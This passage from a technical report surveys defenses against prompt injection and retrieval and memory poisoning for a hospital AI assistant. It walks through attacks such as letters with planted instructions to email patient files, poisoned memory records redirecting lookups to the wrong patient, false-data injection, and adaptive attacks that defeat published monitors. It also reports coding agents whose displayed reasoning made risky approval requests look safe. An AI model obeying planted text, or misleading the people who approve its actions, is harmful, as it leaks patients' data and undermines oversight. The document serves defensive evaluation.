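The guarantee fell to zero when half of the ten passages were planted. It also can't certify a live answer, because calculating it requires the clean passages and the correct answer. A hospital could use it on a test set to learn what share of its questions the system would still answer correctly with one planted passage.

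Answering from each passage separately also works badly for some questions. If a doctor asks about a dose and each guideline covers only part of the question, no single passage gives the right dose. Answering from small groups of passages helps, but one planted passage can then corrupt the answer from its whole group.

### Planning before reading

Voting doesn't help when the assistant has to act on a single text, such as a letter, because that text may be the planted one. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends the plan-then-execute design, in which the agent makes its whole plan before it reads any untrusted data and can't change the plan afterwards. If a doctor asks for a summary of a referral letter, the plan is to open the letter, summarize it and display the summary. A line in the letter telling the assistant to email the patient's file has no effect because the plan has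 no email step.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that, in a closely related design, an injection can't add a tool call but can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. A fixed plan would therefore keep KidnapRAG's documents from adding searches, but it wouldn't stop plan injection, in which the attacker edits the stored plan.

PlanGuard, which Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, describe, adds a plan to an existing agent as a reference. A separate planner receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and lists the actions the request calls for. The agent works as usual, but software intercepts every tool call and applies two checks:

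1. A fixed rule compares the call with the list. An exact match goes ahead, and a call to a tool that isn't on the list is blocked.
2. If the tool is on the list but the details differ, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" for "last_week", or a sign of hijacking.

Gong and Deng tested this on the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents with tools. They told the agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, to obey any command in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to attacks wouldn't hide the defense's effect. The defense cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero. The first check alone also did this, but it wrongly blocked 27% of harmless actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the second check cut these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

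Gong and Deng report no task-completion rate, so it is uncertain how much the defense hinders ordinary work. The benchmark has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, which suggests that most attacks needed a tool outside the list. Those attacks are easier to stop than one that exploits a request such as "Pay the bill in the email", where the planner can approve a payment but cannot determine the right account.

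### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls the values that a plan uses as well as its steps. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains, one model turns the user's request into a short program and never receives the retrieved text. A second, quarantined model extracts values from the retrieved text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the operator's rules before every tool call.

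Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to tell a patient's family physician about a new drug. The program opens the discharge summary, has the quarantined model extract the physician's name, looks up the address and tries to email the physician. A rule allows the email only if the address comes from the hospital's directory, so the system blocks it if the address comes from a referral letter, however convincing the letter is.

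Other teams tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and found that it was very secure but that agents completed far fewer tasks with it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reported that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also measured a 0% attack success rate, with 48% of tasks completed, compared with 73% for an undefended agent. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut task completion by more than half.

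CaMeL lowers task completion less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for groups of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so these figures measure only the loss from planning first.

Most of the failures happened because the program had to commit to its steps too early. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, one agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different date or machine, and the program carried on. In a hospital, that could mean reporting Monday's blood test when the doctor asked for Tuesday's.

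Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database and included them in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it trusted an instruction hidden in the database and emailed the details to an outside address. They propose passing instructions and data between agents separately, and keeping the data away from the model that plans.

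Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels. Most of the improvement was on older models. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5, although the researchers warn that attacks adapted to those models might succeed more often.

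### Checking each action as the agent works

SIEVE and AgentArmor let the agent change course during a task, and check each action before it happens.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, first turn the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls. For each detail of a call, the graph records where the value should come from, such as the request itself or a particular field in an earlier result. Ordinary code approves any action that matches. Everything else goes to a second stage, which calculates

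score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × contribution + 0.1 × provenance + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Relevance measures how closely the agent's reason for the action resembles the request, and contribution is a language model's estimate of whether the task needs the action. Provenance is the source's reliability, and risk depends on the tool. SIEVE approves an action that scores at least 0.8, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between.

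These weights leave most of the decision to the language model. Suppose a letter with a provenance score of 0 prompts the agent to send an email, for which SIEVE sets the risk at 0.5. If relevance is 0.9 and the model scores contribution at 1.0, the total is 0.09 + 0.70 + 0 + 0.05, or 0.84, and the email goes out without confirmation. The hospital would need a separate rule that always requires confirmation for emails to outside addresses.

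AgentArmor builds its graph from what the agent has done so far. A language model works out which earlier texts influenced each tool call, and software labels every item for confidentiality and integrity (how far the system can trust it). Anything derived from several sources gets its sources' strictest confidentiality label and lowest integrity label. AgentArmor stops the run if confidential data is about to reach a less protected destination, or if low-integrity text is about to control a step that requires high integrity.

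| Defense and benchmark | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIEVE, AgentLure | 33.1% | 5.94% | 100% | 97.5% |
| SIEVE, AgentDojo | 11.99% | 0.34% | 89.69% | 87.63% |
| AgentArmor, AgentDojo | 41% | 3% | 73% | 72% |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable because the models and attacks differed. Both defenses kept nearly all of the agent's usefulness when there was no attack. But stopping an attack doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the user's task. Under attack, the agent with SIEVE completed 43.8% of the AgentLure tasks, slightly fewer than the undefended agent's 47.5%.

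Both defenses depend on a language model's judgment. When another model rewrote the AgentLure attacks using SIEVE's scoring rules and its record of the earlier attempt, the success rate rose from 5.94% to 7.5%. The increase is small, but the attacker had only one try per case.

### Delegated instructions, false values and poisoned memory

An agent can't plan some tasks, such as "follow the instructions in the ward manager's email", until it has read the text. In all 19 successful attacks against SIEVE on AgentLure, Liang and colleagues found that the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an email, calendar entry or other source, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions, so the agent had no genuine version to compare them with. AgentArmor failed similarly when a user asked it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Wang and colleagues found that forbidding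 such delegation caught more attacks but also blocked legitimate work.

An attacker can also feed false values into a fixed plan. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested planted text that imitates the trusted parts of a record, such as the sender's name on an email. The agent still does what the user asked, but with the attacker's data. The table shows how often 108 such attacks succeeded against agents running on GPT-5.2.

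| Defense | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Fixed plan (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without rules about data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with rules | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with rules and strict tracking | 0% |

Ordinary planted instructions succeeded against the same undefended agent only 0.2% of the time, so the fact that an agent resists instructions is poor evidence that it resists false data. Choi and colleagues attribute CaMeL's 23.1% to a bug that dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted values. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% when undefended.

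Strict tracking also covers the data that a program's choices depend on. Suppose a program reads a confidential test result and sends an outside clinic one of two standard messages depending on the result. Neither message contains the result, but the clinic can infer it from which one arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels attached only to copied data miss this kind of leak.

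Memory creates a different problem because it can reach the model that makes the plan. The separation works only if the planner receives nothing an attacker could have written. If the planner retrieves worked examples from a shared memory bank, it can receive a MINJA record that lists patient A's data under patient B's number before planning starts. The program then opens B's record as its first planned step, and every later check treats that step as legitimate. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly warn that an agent's history may contain text derived from untrusted sources, and that it should stay out of the context for later requests.

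PlanGuard's planner avoids this because it receives no memory. An agent like EHRAgent, which uses past examples to plan, would have to stop using them or use only examples that staff had approved. The hospital could also give memory records to the quarantined model as data, but the model could still return a false record number.

### Permissions, confirmation and ways out

Least privilege, a simpler measure, can provide much of the same protection. It means giving the assistant only the access that the current task needs. A session that summarizes referral letters doesn't need the email tool, and answering a question about one patient doesn't require the whole ward's records. Progent, a system that enforces such limits on tools and their inputs, reduced the success rate of Choi and colleagues' false-data attacks from 49.1% to 22.2%, while task completion fell only from 86.5% to 81.4%. The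 remaining attacks show how hard it is to write complete rules. For example, if a doctor may email any outside practice, a rule that allows outside email also allows email to an attacker's address.

The assistant should need a person's approval for actions that staff can't undo, such as sending a file outside the hospital or changing a prescription. This safeguard fails if that person relies on the assistant's account of what happened. Choi and colleagues found that three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, displayed approval requests before adding an outsider's code to a project. But planted text had led the agents to act as if they had already reviewed harmless code, so the reasoning they displayed made the request look safe.

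The hospital's confirmation screen should therefore take its facts from trusted databases and the pending action. For an email, it should show the recipient's full address, whether the directory lists it, and the actual attachments. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that planted text can alter a drafted reply even when the plan and the recipient are correct, so the doctor also needs to read the message. If the screen appeared often, doctors would soon approve requests out of habit, so it should appear only for the few actions that justify it.

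The last measure is to keep private data from leaving by restricting recipients, outside web requests, and images and links in displayed answers. EchoLeak showed that a list of approved web domains isn't enough by itself.

### A wrong-patient lookup and an email leak

These measures perform differently in two cases at the hospital. In one, a doctor asks for patient A's latest blood test, and a planted memory record redirects the assistant to patient B. In the other, a doctor asks for a summary of a referral letter, and the letter contains an instruction to email the patient's file to an outside address.

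| Measure | Would it stop the wrong-patient lookup? | Would it stop the email leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made from the request alone | Yes, if the assistant also gets A's record number from somewhere other than memory | Yes, because a summary needs no email step |
| CaMeL's rules about data | Yes, if record numbers must come from the patient index | Yes |
| SIEVE or AgentArmor | Perhaps, depending on a model's judgment | Probably |
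| Least privilege | Yes, if this request gives access only to A's record | Yes, if the session has no email tool |
| Confirmation of irreversible acts | No, because opening a record doesn't trigger it | Yes, if the doctor notices the address |
| No route out for private data | No, because nothing leaves the hospital | Yes |

Almost any of these measures stops the email leak. The wrong-patient lookup is harder to stop because every step looks like ordinary work and the doctor is allowed to see both records. The surest safeguard is to take the record number from the patient index and display the patient's name and date of birth from the opened record beside the result.

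The email case also becomes harder if the doctor asks the assistant to reply to the physician named in the letter. The plan then properly includes an email, so the attacker only has to supply a false address. A fixed plan would send the file to the attacker, but a rule that accepts addresses only from the directory would stop it. If the letter instead leaks the data through an image, as EchoLeak's email did, checks on tool calls may miss the leak, so the software that displays the answer has to block it.

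## Designing the test and judging a reported success rate

The hospital needs to test whether its controls work and to interpret the success rates that researchers and vendors report. Both are easier if the tester measures each stage of an attack separately.

### Multiplying the stages

For an attack through an agent's memory, the overall success rate is

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, once stored) × P(adopted, once retrieved)

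Suppose the assistant stores 80% of an attacker's records, retrieves a stored record for 50% of doctors' related questions, and follows it in 30% of those cases. The attack then succeeds 12% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3). A control that halves any one of these rates halves the overall success rate. For a planted document, the first rate is how often it is accepted into the store.

Each stage's success rate has to be measured only on cases that passed the previous stage. In Korn's test of basic RAG, the retriever returned the plain false passage for about 61.5% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 52.1% of those. Multiplying these rates gives 32.0%, close to the measured overall success rate of 32.8%. The difference probably comes from questions where the model gave the false answer without seeing the passage.

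A tester who puts the planted text into every prompt measures adoption over all questions, including those for which the retriever would never have returned that text. This invented example shows how misleading the resulting rate can be.

| Questions | Planted text retrieved | False answer given |
|---|---|---|
| 50 about a rarely used drug | 45 (90%) | 36 (80% of those retrieved) |
| 50 about a common drug | 5 (10%) | 1 (20% of those retrieved) |
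| All 100 | 50 (50%) | 37 (74% of those retrieved) |

The attack succeeds on 37% of the questions. If the tester had put the text into all 100 prompts, adoption would have averaged 50%, and multiplying that by the retrieval rate would have given only 25%.

Multiplying the best results from different papers does not give a reliable success rate for a combined attack. MINJA's average storage rate was 98.2%, optimized tokens reached nearly perfect recall on several collections, and PoisonedRAG got its false answer 97% of the time on one question set. Nobody has tested the combined attack, which would almost always succeed if these rates could be multiplied. The three experiments used different texts, stores and models, and PoisonedRAG's rate came from prompts that often contained only planted passages.

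### Benchmarks that use one protocol

A benchmark that runs many attacks under the same conditions avoids some of these problems. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defenses, using GPT-4o-mini and the top five retrieved passages. They also made two larger versions of each question set by adding passages that supported the correct answers. The table gives attack success rates for Natural Questions.

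| Attack | Original store | More correct passages | Many more correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, prose | 88% | 50% | 20% |

Much of the drop happened at retrieval. For the prose version, a score combining the share of planted texts that were retrieved and the share of retrieved texts that were planted fell from 0.95 to 0.17. The protection was weaker on MS MARCO, where the prose version still succeeded 44% of the time in the largest store.

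Some attacks did worse than their original papers reported. PoisonedRAG's lower success rate may be due to the change of model, but an attack called Phantom never succeeded on any question set, even though the researchers tried to reproduce it faithfully.

TrustRAG, which filters passages and then has the model resolve conflicts, did best among the defenses. On the original Natural Questions store, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5%. But in the Phantom test, where there was no successful attack to stop, it reduced the share of questions answered correctly from 99% to 82%.

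Even a shared protocol can favor a defense if the planted texts are easy to recognize. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 evaluations of defenses, including that benchmark. At least eight used planted texts that contained the exact target question, and another five used texts that could be recognized by their length or repetition. They then deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's texts and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them, but the share missed by the RAGuard filter rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

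The hospital could run into a problem found in Kumar and Sahaym's medical collection. The planted texts were so much shorter than the genuine ones that a detector caught them all, with no false alarms, just by counting words. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted texts to a normal length with scrambled words, TrustRAG's first stage went from missing none to missing 82.7%. Their own detector missed 98.6% at its alarm threshold, although its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks planted texts above genuine ones, was still 95.3%. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a detector will flag planted texts. These tests used only 40 questions per collection, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the changes are too large to be due to chance.

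The scoring rule can also change which defense looks best. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran each question four ways: with and without planted text, each with and without a defense. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, the false answer appeared in 60 of 100 outputs both with and without their version of TrustRAG. When a language model judged whether each output endorsed the false answer, the count was 35 without the defense and 11 with it. Many of the defended outputs mentioned the false answer only to question it.

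The judge agreed with people on 64 of the 69 outputs for which it gave a definite yes or no, but it gave no definite answer on another 26. By the judge's count, warning the model about unreliable evidence raised endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61%. The model was small (Llama 3 8B), but the result shows why even harmless-looking instructions need testing.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,200 web-style pages for testing planted instructions. Removing hidden page elements and invisible characters, and requiring a citation for every sentence, together cut attack success from 24.9% to 4.7%. The two cleaning steps reduced the share of questions the system answered by about two percentage points, which is a small loss. The hospital could clean incoming letters in the same way.

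### What a report has to state

A success rate is hard to use unless the report gives the following information.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The attacker's access and knowledge | A patient who can only ask questions can't do what an employee with editing rights can |
| What the store or memory already held | Correct passages weaken many attacks, and existing records weakened MINJA |
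| The retriever, chunk size, k and any reranker | Each can decide whether the planted text reaches the model |
| Where the questions came from, and whether the attacker saw them | Copying a test question is easier than predicting a doctor's wording |
| The model's exact version and its safeguards | Results for a 2023 model say little about a current one |
| How success was judged | Mentioning a false dose is different from recommending it |
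| The false-alarm rate at the threshold in use | A filter can stop every attack by rejecting everything |
| The number of trials, and which cases the rate covers | A rate can look high or low because of the cases left out |

Researchers may index only a tiny part of a dataset, as Lu and colleagues did with Natural Questions, so the dataset's name isn't enough to show what the store held. Studies also rarely test with realistic questions. Of the 15 evaluation studies in the survey by Xu and colleagues, only one centers on future questions that the attacker doesn't know.

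The last row of the table matters because the same experiment can produce several legitimate success rates. Korn reports four for the plain false passage in basic RAG.

| Questions counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 32.8% |
| Those for which the planted text was retrieved | 52.1% |
| Those the system answered correctly before the attack | 30.7% |
| Those that meet both conditions | 49.3% |

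The first rate is the best guide to overall risk, and the second to how the model handles a planted text it reads.

*InceptionRAG* (2026) reports a "bypass rate" that covers only attacks that succeed without a defense. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks succeed without a defense, and 20 of those 50 still succeed with one. The bypass rate is 40%, but those 20 are 20% of all attacks. The measure also leaves out attacks that succeed only when the defense is on. Dahal and Xiong checked 20 apparent cases by hand and confirmed six.

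### How many trials are enough

If an attack fails in all 30 trials, its true success rate could still be almost 10%. An attack with a true rate of p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
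| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Some papers use a stricter two-sided limit, which is 11.6% for 30 trials.

The formula assumes independent trials. Asking one question 300 times shows how consistently the assistant answers that question, but not how it would handle 300 different ones. Dahal and Xiong calculated their uncertainty by group because each group of ten questions shared planted passages.

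Comparing two systems takes many trials. Dahal and Xiong tested one defense on 100 questions and found no net change in how often the false answer appeared, but their results were consistent with anything from an increase of 10 percentage points to a reduction of 9.

### Attackers who know the defense

Running many trials doesn't help if they all use attacks the defense was built to stop. Real attackers can study a product, see what fails and try something else, so a fair test gives the attackers a description of the defense and time to work around it.

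Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this for 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers' automated attacks all used the same loop: propose a text, score the result, and use the best attempts to write the next ones. They ran the loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, or a language model that rewrote earlier attempts. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

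The table covers the eight defenses tested on AgentDojo. The rates are for the attack in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts.

| Defense | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
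| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The first two defenses had held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to as little as 1%, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign had been 2%. The other four defenses, two of them against jailbreaks, also failed. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

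These rates don't predict how often a patient at the portal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so they set no tight limit on computing power and let their search against the detectors use each detector's confidence score. They also placed the malicious text directly in a tool's output, so it didn't have to be retrieved first. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

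Defenses against poisoning have the same weakness. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79% to 1% with three layers of checks. When the attacker left out the copied question and gave each document a plausible title, the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a system with no defense. Guo and Wei found a much smaller increase, from 4.3% to 5.4%, but they used a set of adapted prompts and did not test attackers who fully know the system's prompts, which they left for future work. A report that calls its attack "adaptive" should therefore describe what the attacker knew and how many attempts they had.

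### A test plan for the hospital assistant

The test should run on an isolated copy of the assistant with the same model version, retriever, chunk size, k and permissions as the real one. The copy should contain only synthetic patient records, deliver email only to a test mailbox, and have no internet connection.

1. Fill the store and memory to a realistic size. Include drugs and patients with many documents, a few and none.
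2. Collect questions in the words that staff really use, with identifying details removed. Keep the test questions from the people who write the planted texts.
3. Give one team only a patient's portal account, and let another also send letters and emails. After a first round, describe the controls to both teams and give them a week to adapt.
4. Run each question four ways, as Dahal and Xiong did, and save what the assistant stored, retrieved, answered and did.
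5. Have clinicians check a sample of the automatic scores, and every apparent success.

The hospital should set the pass criteria before the test starts. These are examples.

| Test, with all controls on | Trials | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's queries try to redirect doctors to the wrong record | 300 | No wrong record opened, and no patient-written memory in a staff prompt |
| A letter tries to send a patient's file outside | 300 | Nothing leaves by email, image or link |
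| A letter or guideline gives a false maximum dose | 300 | At most 3 answers present it as correct |
| Staff ask ordinary questions, with nothing planted | 300 | The controls spoil at most 6 answers that were correct without them |
| Staff submit honest corrections, such as a moved record | 100 | The assistant accepts at least 95, after confirmation if necessary |

Each trial should use a different question or correction. Even a pass leaves some risk. Three false doses in 300 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 2.6%, and six spoiled answers are compatible with a true loss of about 4%. If clinicians consider 2.6% too high for false doses, they need a stricter limit and more trials.

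The last two tests measure lost usefulness, the extra seconds per answer, and the number of confirmations staff have to give. Without these tests, an assistant that refused every question would pass.

The hospital should list the adapting teams' results separately, with the number of attempts before each success. These teams will keep refining whatever works, so their success rate doesn't estimate how often an ordinary attack would succeed. One working method is enough to require a fix, and the saved records show which stage needs it. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the model, the retriever or the assistant's permissions change.
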